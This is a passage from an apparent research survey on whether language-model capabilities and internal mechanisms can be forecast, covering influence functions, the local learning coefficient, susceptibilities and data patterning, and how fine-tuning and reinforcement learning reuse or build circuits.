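Estimating these probabilities takes many training runs, because if three of ten seeds succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. To reduce the computation needed with real language models, Zhao and colleagues reset only the last attention layer and the readout of trained Qwen2.5 models, then trained each model further with 80 different seeds. On MMLU, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, largely according to whether they had relearned how to answer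 multiple-choice questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently relearned the format. Luck may therefore matter mainly near the size at which an ability first becomes learnable. Zhao and colleagues did not test whether success rates in small models can predict the rate in a larger one.

### Skills as discrete units

Averaging over many skills can hide jumps, just as averaging over seeds can. Michaud, Liu and colleagues proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) that this is why the loss falls so smoothly. They hypothesized that a model's knowledge consists of discrete skills, each of which it either has or lacks, that some skills are useful far more often than others, and that models learn the most useful ones first.

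Suppose that the k-th most useful skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α), and that each missing skill adds a fixed amount of loss whenever it is needed. A model with the first n skills still pays for all the rest, which add up to roughly

remaining loss ∝ 1/n^α.

The loss follows a smooth power law, even though the model learns each skill in one step. If α is 0.5, a model needs four times as many skills to halve the remaining loss.

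The formula predicts how many skills a larger model will gain, but not which ones. To predict the next skill, a forecaster would need a list of skills that includes those no model has learned yet, an estimate of how much each would reduce the loss on the training data, and the number of skills a model of a given size can learn. Michaud and colleagues looked for skills in a small language model by grouping predictions that would change its weights in similar ways. One group consisted of predictions that continued numbered lists. But they searched among predictions the model already made confidently, so they found skills it already had.

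The order in which models learn skills would also have to be stable. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* found a fairly stable order for simple tasks, but it varied between seeds. Skills can also depend on each other, as an induction head depends on a previous-token head, so frequency alone wouldn't determine which skill a model learns next.

### What changes inside as models grow

A first step would be to list the concepts inside models of different sizes. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) compared the Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on about 26,000 exam questions. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks an activation down into a few recognisable features. Theirs allowed only one feature per activation, so it effectively sorted the questions into groups. Another language model then labelled the groups with topics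 such as "Newton's Laws Applications".

Fewer than 5% of these concepts were active in models below 200 million parameters, but about 95% were active at 410 million. The share rose similarly during the training of the 12-billion-parameter model, from under 3% for the first 1,000 steps to over 99% by the end. Features for physics and mathematics began to appear almost immediately, while those for history and biology were absent until about step 10,000.

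These results can't serve as a forecast because Sawmya and colleagues took the list of concepts from the finished 12-billion-parameter model. They rotated the smaller models' activations to match that model's as closely as possible and looked for the same features, so a concept that a small model represents differently could appear to be missing. It is also unclear what the jump at 410 million parameters means for behaviour. Recognising that a question is about physics is much easier than answering it, and far larger models in Wei and colleagues' examples still scored around chance on MMLU.

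*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) comes closer to the evidence a forecaster needs, because it connects an internal mechanism to a particular ability. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue correctly with "an", a model must already represent the upcoming word "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always produced "a". The 4 and 8 billion parameter models sometimes produced "an" correctly, and the 14 billion parameter model did so more than 80% of the time.

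The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models already had features for the planned word. When Hanna and Ameisen made these features five times stronger on examples that the models had got wrong, the models became much more likely to choose "an". Strengthening random features didn't help. So the mechanism was present, and could produce the right answer, at sizes where the behaviour was still unreliable.

Someone who had examined only the 4-billion-parameter model might have predicted that the larger one would succeed. However, the 4-billion-parameter model already gave better answers than smaller models did, so an ordinary test would have given the same hint. The mechanism was also a poor predictor of harder kinds of planning. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, even the large ones seldom chose earlier words to suit the rhyme.

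Other studies use internals to estimate how a later model performs, but only once that model exists. Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, trained a probe to estimate from a model's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. When a probe trained at step 200,000 was applied to the final checkpoint and given one question that the model would usually get right and one that it would usually get wrong, it ranked them correctly about 75% of the time. Probing takes three minutes instead of an hour of testing, but it requires the final checkpoint's activations, so it can't forecast that checkpoint's performance before the checkpoint exists.

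The probe's estimates may also depend more on the questions than on the model. When Liu, Lun and their co-workers damaged a checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, its actual average score fell from 50% to 29%, but the probe's estimate fell only from 52% to 46%.

### The missing comparison

As of December 2026, nobody has published a test that uses smaller models' internals to forecast a capability of a larger model the researchers hadn't examined. So nobody has shown that internal measurements forecast such capabilities better than extrapolating losses or benchmark scores across model sizes. Howe's alarm for induction worked on a wider model than the ones used to design it, but it relied on measurements of that model's own attention heads during training. Howe treats forecasting across sizes as a separate problem.

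Researchers could run such a test on an open family like Pythia. They would use the small models to choose an internal score, then publish a probability for each capability at the larger sizes. For comparison, they would make the same forecasts from loss, compute, fine-tuning and output probabilities. Internals are most likely to improve the forecasts where all the small models still score at chance, because Krajewski and colleagues' method doesn't apply there and the fine-tuning method has predicted capabilities only up to about four times the small models' compute.

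Small models may not contain the evidence a forecaster needs. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiment, no two-layer model learned the general method, but some three-layer models learned it very well. The two-layer models might contain no early version of that method. Larger models tend to learn useful attention patterns earlier and more reliably, but a forecaster would still have to know which pattern to look for and recognise it in a network with different layers and heads.

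## Can the effect of training data on internal structure be calculated in advance?

Developers choose a model's training data but can't directly choose the mechanisms it learns. If they could calculate how a change in the data would alter the model's internals, they could forecast its effects before training began. Training consists of many small steps, and the effect of one step is easy to calculate.

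### One training step

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step on example i moves the weights a short distance against its gradient, g_i. If g_j is the gradient of the loss on another example, j, that loss changes by approximately

change in loss on j = −η (g_i · g_j),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose the gradients are (1, 2) and (3, −1). Their dot product is 1, so with a learning rate of 0.01, a step on i lowers the loss on j by 0.01. If the second gradient were (3, −2), the dot product would be −1 and the same step would raise the loss on j by 0.01. The formula also works for other outputs, and for internal quantities such as a head's attention to the previous token, if that quantity's gradient takes the place of g_j.

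The calculation assumes that the gradients don't change during the step. If a single weight w starts at 1 and the loss is w², a learning rate of 0.01 gives a predicted fall in loss of 0.04 and an actual fall of 0.0396. With a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted fall is 2, which is impossible because the loss starts at 1 and can't go below 0.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if one training example had counted slightly more or less. Statisticians developed the technique decades ago, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted it to modern machine learning. For any quantity φ that depends on the weights,

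influence of example i on φ = −(gradient of φ) · H⁻¹ g_i.

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Extra emphasis on example i pushes the weights against g_i. The other examples limit how far the weights move, strongly in directions where the loss curves sharply and very little where it is flat, so the formula includes the inverse of H.

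The simplest model is a single number fitted to its data by least squares, which makes it the mean. Trained on 1, 2 and 6, it equals 3. The influence formula predicts that removing the 6 would lower it to 2, but the true answer is 1.5. With 100 copies of each number, the prediction for removing a single 6 is 2.99 and the true answer is 2.98997. The approximation is accurate only when the removed examples are a small part of the data. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, make the same point about removing whole groups of examples. For linear models, they got better predictions by adding a second-order term.

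A neural network's loss is completely flat in many directions, so H often has no inverse, and researchers usually add a small constant to make the calculation possible. H is also far too large to store for a big model. EK-FAC approximates H layer by layer, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) uses this approximation to trace induction heads back to training examples.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why the predictions often disagree with the results of retraining a network. They found three main reasons:

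- Influence functions describe a change to the trained model, while retraining starts again from random weights and may reach a different solution.
- The added constant keeps the predicted weights close to the old ones.
- Most networks stop training before they reach a minimum, so retraining also includes the effect of training for longer.

The errors from treating the change as linear, and from solving the equations approximately, were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions estimate quite accurately how the existing model would change if an example were dropped while the model's predictions were kept much the same. Somebody planning a new training run instead needs to know how the model would differ if it were retrained without the example.

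### Influence as a covariance

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian. They consider a whole cloud of weight settings around the trained model, in which settings with a lower loss are more probable. Bayesian statistics calls such a distribution a posterior. Within this cloud,

influence of example i on φ = −covariance(loss on i, φ).

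Here is an example with only three weight settings, all equally probable:

| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 | Influence of the training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the training example | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | |
| Loss on test A | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.013 |
| Loss on test B | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 | +0.040 |

Settings that do better on the training example also do better on A and worse on B. Giving the training example more emphasis makes those settings more probable, so we can predict without retraining that the expected loss will fall on A and rise on B.

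To collect the settings, Kreer and colleagues continue training the finished model while adding random noise and a pull back towards the original weights. They record the losses along the way. This sampling procedure is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

They tested the forecasts by retraining a small image classifier on many random subsets of its data and comparing the actual losses with the predicted ones. The covariance method did about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better on small datasets and slightly worse on large ones. It did worse than EK-FAC when they fine-tuned Pythia-14M, and they attribute this to the difficulty of sampling from a language model's posterior. On the largest Pythia models they tried, the covariance method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC, but the accuracy of its predictions there is unknown because retraining those models would have taken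 too much compute.

### Influence can change sign during training

The same training example can help a model at one stage of training and harm it at another. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, using a small network that learned the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, and later mammals from birds. Giving "dog" more weight in training improved the network's answers about "sparrow" in the first period, when it treated both simply as animals, but made them worse when it was learning to separate mammals from birds.

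Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. Lee and colleagues also removed it for only short periods, and the loss changed most when they removed it when its calculated influence was at its peak.

There is a theoretical reason for such peaks. During an abrupt transition, the posterior divides between an old solution with probability π and a new one with probability 1 − π. This adds a term to the covariance of the losses on examples i and j:

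π(1 − π) × (difference in loss on i) × (difference in loss on j),

where each difference is between the two solutions. The first factor is 0.25 when the solutions are equally probable and only 0.05 when one has 95% of the probability. Influence should therefore peak in the middle of a transition, most of all for examples on which the two solutions disagree. In language models, Lee and colleagues found sudden changes in the influence of delimiters and repeated sequences around known transitions.

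This makes long forecasts harder, because an influence measured early in training may have the opposite sign later, and influences are least stable around the transitions forecasters most want to predict.

### The local learning coefficient

The flat directions that make the classical formula fail also contain information about the model. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory studies statistical models in which many different weight settings produce the same behaviour. Its central measure for a particular trained model is the local learning coefficient (LLC). In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined the LLC and found a way to estimate it for neural networks.

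Suppose we allow a model's loss to rise by at most a small amount ε. Some nearby weight settings meet this condition, and together they fill a certain volume. When we reduce ε, the volume shrinks. If it shrinks quickly, the data determine the weights tightly. If it shrinks slowly, the weights have a lot of freedom and the solution is simple in the sense that it takes little information to specify. Leaving out a logarithmic factor that sometimes appears, the volume follows

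V(ε) = c × ε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the LLC. Halving the tolerance multiplies the volume by 2^(−λ). Lau and colleagues give two examples with two weights each:

| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Volume left when the tolerance halves |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 50% |
| w₁² × w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 84% |

In the second example, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the other weight can take any value. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters and no such freedom has an LLC of d/2, but a neural network's LLC can be much lower.

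Nobody can measure these volumes directly in a large network, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling weights near the trained model with SGLD and measuring how much higher the loss is on average than at the trained model. If the loss hardly rises, the LLC is low.

The LLC matters for forecasting because of its role in choosing between solutions. In Bayesian inference with n training examples, the posterior favours the solution with the lowest free energy, which is approximately

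free energy = n × loss + LLC × ln n.

Consider a simple solution with loss 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and a complex one with loss 0.49 and an LLC of 20:

| Training examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569 | 628 | Simple |
| 20,000 | 10,099 | 9,998 | Complex |

The preference switches at about 9,100 examples, although neither solution has changed. If the two solutions have the same loss, the preference depends only on their LLCs, and the odds in favour of the simpler one are roughly n, the number of examples, raised to the power of the difference in LLC. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are 100 to 1.

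### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters. They marked a boundary wherever the LLC curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in the model on either side:

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
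| 0–900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms previous-token heads |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |

They found nothing notable in the fifth and final stage. Other seeds gave similar stages. The method needs no knowledge of the mechanism, which is an advantage over measures like restricted loss in the grokking experiments.

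Still, the stages explain a training run only after it has finished. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries by smoothing the LLC curve and finding where it was nearly flat, but one can't tell from a curve that has just levelled off what the model will learn next. They also hadn't established that changes in the LLC cause changes in structure. The LLC fell in the third stage, whereas it rises in the transitions that motivated their method, and they describe a full theory of the falls as an open problem.

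### Susceptibilities

The LLC depends on the data as well as the model, since different data give a different loss. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined a quantity called a susceptibility to measure how fast the LLC changes as the data change. The term comes from physics, where it describes how strongly a material responds to a magnetic field.

They calculate it in three steps:

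1. Choose a component of the model, such as one attention head, and hold all the other weights at their trained values. Let φ be the amount by which the loss rises as the head's own weights vary. The average of φ over the posterior reflects how tightly the data constrain the head, and is closely related to an LLC for that head alone.
2. Choose a small change in the data, for example replacing a fraction h of ordinary text with computer code.
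3. Calculate how fast the average of φ changes with h, divided by a scaling constant.

The answer is again a covariance:

susceptibility = −covariance(φ, loss on the new data − loss on the old data).

Like Kreer and colleagues' measure of influence, Baker and colleagues' method needs only samples around the existing model, but it predicts a change in a measure of internal structure rather than the loss on a test example.

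The change in the data can be as small as extra emphasis on one token in one context. Baker and colleagues calculated the susceptibility of each of the 16 heads in Hoogland and colleagues' model to many such changes, and looked for the main patterns in the resulting table. The first pattern accounted for over 95% of the variation in each layer. A much weaker pattern distinguished the induction circuit from the other heads.

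Larger models show some of the same organisation. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find 510 interpretable groups of tokens in Pythia-14M, about half of which matched features from a sparse autoencoder. The groups stayed coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), researchers have applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model.

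### The patterning equation

If susceptibilities predict how a change in training data alters a model's internals, they can also be used in reverse. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start with a desired change in structure and calculate the data that should produce it.

They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with one row for each structural measurement and one column for each training sample. Let dh be a list of small changes in the emphasis on each sample, and dμ the resulting changes in the measurements. For small changes,

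dμ = χ dh.

Each measurement changes by the sum of the samples' separate effects. To go the other way, Wang and Murfet use

dh = χ⁺ dμ,

where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ. Usually there are far more samples than measurements, so many different data changes would achieve the same target. The pseudoinverse picks the smallest one.

Suppose there are two samples and two possible solutions, A and B, which both fit the training data perfectly. Emphasising the first sample raises A's LLC at a rate of 2 and has no effect on B's. The second sample does the opposite. The rows of χ are then (2, 0) and (0, 2). To favour A, we want to lower its LLC by ε and raise B's by ε, so the target is (−ε, +ε). The equation gives

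dh = (−ε/2, +ε/2).

We should weight the first sample slightly less and the second slightly more. Multiplying back confirms this, since 2 × (−ε/2) = −ε and 2 × (ε/2) = ε.

Two solutions that respond to the same samples are harder to separate. If the rows were (2, 1.9) and (1.9, 2), the required data change would be (−10ε, +10ε), 20 times as large for the same target. If the rows were identical, no reweighting of these samples could favour one solution over the other. This is a problem in practice because the equation holds only for small data changes, and separating closely related structures may require large ones.

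### Strengthening and suppressing induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter model. They calculated the susceptibilities of its 16 heads to each token, then scored each token by how strongly its susceptibilities fitted the pattern associated with induction. The highest-scoring tokens tended to be repeats, such as the second occurrence of a rare biological term. They then trained new models in which those tokens counted 0, 1, 2 or 4 times as much as usual towards the loss, with four seeds for each weighting.

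The results went in the predicted direction. With a weight of 0, the models formed almost no induction heads. With weights of 2 and 4, the heads formed sooner and became stronger. Ordinarily trained models typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

With a weight of 0, the intervention also somewhat changed how the heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. The model with ordinary training had the lowest loss on the original data, so forming induction heads early didn't make the model better overall.

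This forecast has two limits. Wang and Murfet predicted whether the circuit would form sooner or later, but not by how many steps. They also measured the susceptibilities in a finished model that already had induction heads. This let them predict how a data change would affect a known structure in new training runs, but they couldn't have used the method to predict the structure before it first appeared.

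A much simpler way to choose the tokens is to search for repeated text. Anyone who knows how an induction head works would expect a model to need such text, and Howe prevented induction by leaving out repeated passages. Wang and Murfet compared different strengths of the same weighting, so their experiment doesn't show whether susceptibilities choose better tokens than this search would.

The researchers had mapped tokens by their susceptibilities, and long runs of spaces formed a distinct fin on the map. In two side experiments, they edited the training data by hand. Shortening the runs of spaces made the fin largely disappear, and replacing half of the closing curly brackets with long runs of brackets produced a new fin.

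### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second main experiment is a better test, because the right data change is harder to guess. In the task, which Li, Kaufmann and co-workers designed in 2025, a model judges whether a sequence of up to 40 brackets is correctly nested. The training data omit every sequence that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is incorrectly nested, such as "))((". A model can therefore answer all the training examples correctly either by checking the nesting or by counting whether the two numbers are equal.

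The omitted sequences serve as an out-of-distribution test of which rule a model has learned. A model that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

Wang and Murfet measured the susceptibility of each solution's LLC to 1,024 training sequences, using three models that had learned each rule. They looked for sequences that affected the two LLCs very differently and found two recognisable types:

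- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Emphasising them should raise the LLC of the nesting rule.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and tend to have more closing than opening brackets for much of their length. Emphasising them should raise the LLC of the counting rule.

Both rules reject both types, so the new training data contained no direct evidence about which rule was right. Wang and Murfet made two datasets, each enriched with one type, measured the LLCs of existing models on both, and then trained 100 new models on each.

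| Training data | Predicted change in LLC | Measured change in LLC | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" | Nesting rises | Nesting rises, counting barely changes | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" | Counting rises | Both fall, nesting by far more | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences in the training data, all 100 models learned to count instead of learning the nesting rule. A person reading the data might well have predicted this wrongly, because near-misses could seem like a good way to teach that rule.

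With more "almost equal" sequences, more models learned the nesting rule, as predicted. However, the calculation behind that prediction was wrong about the LLC of the counting rule, which the extra sequences were meant to raise but instead lowered. The data change still worked because it simplified the nesting rule even more, which widened the LLC gap between the two rules.

### When a small change is too large

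Wang and Murfet suggest that the error may come from applying an equation for infinitesimal changes to a finite one. Their changes were large. They removed about 37,000 of the original data's 100,000 incorrect sequences to make room for the "almost nested" ones, and about 67,000 to make room for the "almost equal" ones. In the example of the mean, removing one number in three was enough to make the linear prediction clearly wrong.

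The new datasets also differed from the ones calculated with the equation. Wang and Murfet took the most extreme sequences they had measured, described them in words, wrote a program to generate similar ones, and added several copies of each, rather than reweighting the measured sequences themselves. For the "almost equal" type, they couldn't see what some slightly more extreme, correctly nested sequences had in common, so they ignored them. They also simplified the equation by assuming that the two rows of χ were uncorrelated and equally large. Any of these steps could have changed the sign.

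Researchers could test these explanations by replacing 1% of the sequences, then 5%, then 20%, and measuring the LLC each time. If the counting rule's LLC rises at first and falls later, the linear prediction was right for small changes and the original change was too big. If it falls from the start, the error has another cause. If the linear range is short, developers could make a series of small changes and recalculate the susceptibilities after each. Wang and Murfet plan to develop such a method, which would adjust the data during training.

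### Does training behave like Bayesian inference?

Susceptibilities and the LLC describe a posterior, which is a distribution over weight settings. But a developer trains one network, and the optimiser follows a single path from its starting weights. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the posterior and this training path is a hypothesis.

There is some evidence that training approximates sampling from a Bayesian posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) compared how often stochastic gradient descent, the standard family of training methods, reached particular solutions with the posterior probabilities of those solutions. The two correlated well on several networks and datasets, though the choice of optimiser also had smaller effects. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which the approximation holds.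 The training steps must be small, and the noise from small batches must vary little across regions of weights.

Other work is more cautious. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) finds little reason to assume in advance that practical training methods prefer the simple solutions that Bayesian inference favours. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that training can get stuck in a poor solution, while the Bayesian posterior cannot. Its Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge agreed with real training partly because the experiments left out the runs that got stuck. Forecasters can't leave out those runs, because they need to predict cases like the small Pythia models that never acquired a capability.

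The bracket experiment also gives a reason for doubt. With 200,000 training examples and equal losses, a difference of 1 in LLC should make the simpler rule about 200,000 times as probable. Yet on the original data, some models learned one rule and some the other. Either the LLCs were almost equal, or smaller terms in the free energy mattered, or the starting weights often decided the outcome. If they did, susceptibilities can predict which rule will become more common but not which one an individual run will learn.

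### Cost and prior knowledge

The method also takes far more computation than training the model. Training the 3-million-parameter model took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes (a forward pass is one run of the model on one text). Calculating the susceptibilities for the induction experiment took about 7.7 billion, roughly 500 times as many. With that much computation, a developer could train the model hundreds of times on different data and observe the results directly.

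Wang and Murfet expect measuring susceptibilities to take less compute relative to training as models get larger. Training compute grows roughly with the square of a model's size if developers increase the data in proportion, while the compute needed to measure a fixed number of components on a fixed set of samples grows linearly. Wang and Murfet also suggest training a separate model to estimate susceptibilities with less compute. Neither idea has yet led to a patterning experiment on a large model.

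The method also requires existing examples of the structures in question, a limitation that more money wouldn't remove. Wang and Murfet needed a model with an induction circuit for one experiment and examples of both bracket rules for the other. They hope the method will eventually help developers avoid unwanted behaviour by making the mechanisms behind it harder to learn. But developers would first need a model that had learned such a mechanism, and a way to recognise it.

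## Does fine-tuning create new mechanisms or reuse old ones?

Developers can examine a model before fine-tuning it, but how much this helps them predict the result depends on what fine-tuning does. If it mostly strengthens, weakens or redirects existing mechanisms, the original model's internals limit what can change, and researchers might find the relevant mechanism beforehand. If fine-tuning often builds new mechanisms, the relevant one may not exist in the original model.

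Fine-tuning doesn't normally add attention heads or neurons, so a mechanism is new only in the sense that existing parts start doing something together that they didn't do before. Subtracting the old model from the new one doesn't reveal whether this has happened. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, point out that any fine-tuned layer can be split exactly:

fine-tuned layer's output = original layer's output + difference,

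where both layers receive the same input. The difference has real effects. When they made it 25% larger in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. But the equation holds whatever the training did, so researchers still have to find out what the difference consists of.

### A better version of the same circuit

Early evidence favoured reuse. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a surprising side effect of fine-tuning Llama-7B, a 2023 model, on arithmetic. The model also became better at tracking which object was in which box. In the task, it read seven statements like "The apple is in Box F" and had to complete "Box F contains the".

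They traced the original model's answers to 72 attention heads in four groups:

1. Structure readers, at the first mention of the box's label, collect information about that statement.
2. Position detectors, at the label in the question, use this to work out where in the text the object is.
3. Position transmitters move the position to the last token.
4. Value fetchers attend to that position and copy the object's name.

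Prakash and colleagues then kept only these 72 heads in each fine-tuned model and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | Only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about 0%, so the old circuit had survived. However, it accounts for only six or seven of the 16 points that arithmetic training added. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original heads. The extra heads did the same jobs, so fine-tuning had added heads to an existing method.

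Someone who knew Llama-7B's circuit could have used it to predict how the fine-tuned models would keep track of boxes, but not that training on arithmetic would make them better at this task.

### Hidden abilities

Fine-tuning can also make an ability seem to disappear. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues trained a small transformer to count particular letters in a string, mostly "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning datasets, every string contained one more "b" than "a", so the model could succeed by counting "a" and adding one.

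The fine-tuned model seems to have relied on the pattern. It failed on strings without the pattern, and a probe could still read the number of a's from its activations. When the model was fine-tuned with a low learning rate, removing only 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's. Jain and colleagues call such a small, localised change a "wrapper" around the old ability.

They repeated the test with models that write children's stories, which they fine-tuned to stop producing plot twists. They then trained the models to write twists again, and compared them with a model that had never seen twists in its original training. Two of the fine-tuned models started level with this control, with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps of retraining they had reached 44% and 56%, while the control had reached 31%. After 300 steps they were at 69% and 81%, and the control was at 44%.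 (The other four fine-tuned models still wrote twists in 31–69% of their stories before any retraining, so they had never fully stopped.)

In these cases, the original model's internals are a better guide to what later training could bring back than the fine-tuned model's behaviour is. The old ability doesn't always survive so well. The probe could recover less of it when the model had barely practised counting b before fine-tuning and Jain and colleagues used a higher learning rate.

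### Learning tasks the original model does badly

Llama-7B could already keep track of what was in each box, which may be why fine-tuning only improved an existing circuit. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose mathematical tasks that models did badly before fine-tuning, such as finding the least common multiple of two numbers. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B and tracked the 5% of connections between components that mattered most to its output. The components in the circuit mostly stayed the same, while the connections changed at two to three times the rate of the components. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit by changing the connections between existing components.

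That is a real exception to the early findings, though the 5% cutoff somewhat exaggerates the rewiring, because tiny changes can move connections near the cutoff into or out of the circuit. The stable components are also weaker evidence of reuse than they seem. The circuits found in the original model reproduced most of its behaviour, but that behaviour was mostly wrong, so the same components could have produced mistakes before fine-tuning and correct answers afterwards.

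The circuit for two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45 was roughly a combination of the circuits for the separate operations. Researchers could find those separate circuits before anyone trains a model on two-step problems, so this result could help with forecasting.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, are a more important case. They often backtrack, writing "Wait" and trying another approach, while the base models they are fine-tuned from rarely do. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated where this backtracking comes from in a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for reasoning. They ran the original Llama on text written by the reasoning model and averaged the original's activations over the tokens shortly before each change of approach. They then subtracted its average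 activation over the text in general to get a steering direction.

Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write words like "wait" much more often, but adding it to the original Llama did not, even though the direction was calculated from the original Llama's activations. The same calculation on the reasoning model's activations gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.74 to the first, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Fine-tuning had apparently attached a new behaviour to a representation that the original model already had.

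This is reuse, but a kind that is hard to predict. Ward and colleagues needed text from the finished reasoning model to find the direction, and steering the original Llama with it would have revealed nothing. The direction is also only part of the mechanism, since it is often active when no backtracking follows.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that training a model on worked solutions added many new attention heads to its circuits for competition mathematics. Their evidence that these heads produce the new ability is mixed. Switching off between five and ten of them in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question exam, from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Doing the same in a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

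### Can reinforcement learning build something new?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Training can only reward what the model already produces at least occasionally. In 2025, Yue and colleagues therefore argued that reinforcement learning often makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Studies of models' internals gave some support to this view. For example, Park and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed far fewer attention heads than training on worked solutions did.

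Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared circuits for science questions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, the new circuit contained 52% of the original circuit's attention heads. After reinforcement learning, it contained 68%. The circuits are so large that much of this overlap would occur by chance. The supervised model's circuit included 46% of all the heads in the model, so a random set of that size would contain about 46% of the original circuit's heads. For reinforcement learning, the equivalent figure is 51%. The overlap after supervised fine-tuning was therefore barely better than chance, and only the reinforcement learning result is much evidence that the original circuit was preserved. Rojas Nunez and colleagues also started reinforcement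 learning from the supervised model, so the two methods didn't have the same starting point.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) make the best case that fine-tuning can create new mechanisms. They trained a transformer from scratch on an artificial language with known rules for replacing letters. For example, one rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another "bc" to "a". The training examples always applied one rule at a time. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter, without checking whether the steps in between were valid.

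Applying one rule at a time took too much space on the harder problems, so the model needed shortcuts, such as going straight from "bae" to "a". On the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve such problems within 16 attempts. Shortcuts that combined successive rules began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single-rule steps by about iteration 12,500. The model reused these shortcuts on later problems.

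Fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts worked less well, and Abdulsalam and colleagues explain why. For a given problem, their reinforcement learning method changes how often the model uses a type of step roughly in proportion to

share of successful attempts that contain it − share of failed attempts that contain it.

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. A valid shortcut appears in 3 of the 4 successes and 2 of the 12 failures. The difference between these rates is 0.75 − 0.17 = +0.58, so the model learns to use the shortcut more. An invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, a difference of 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the model learns to use it less. Fine-tuning on the successes alone would teach the model both shortcuts, because both appear in successful attempts.

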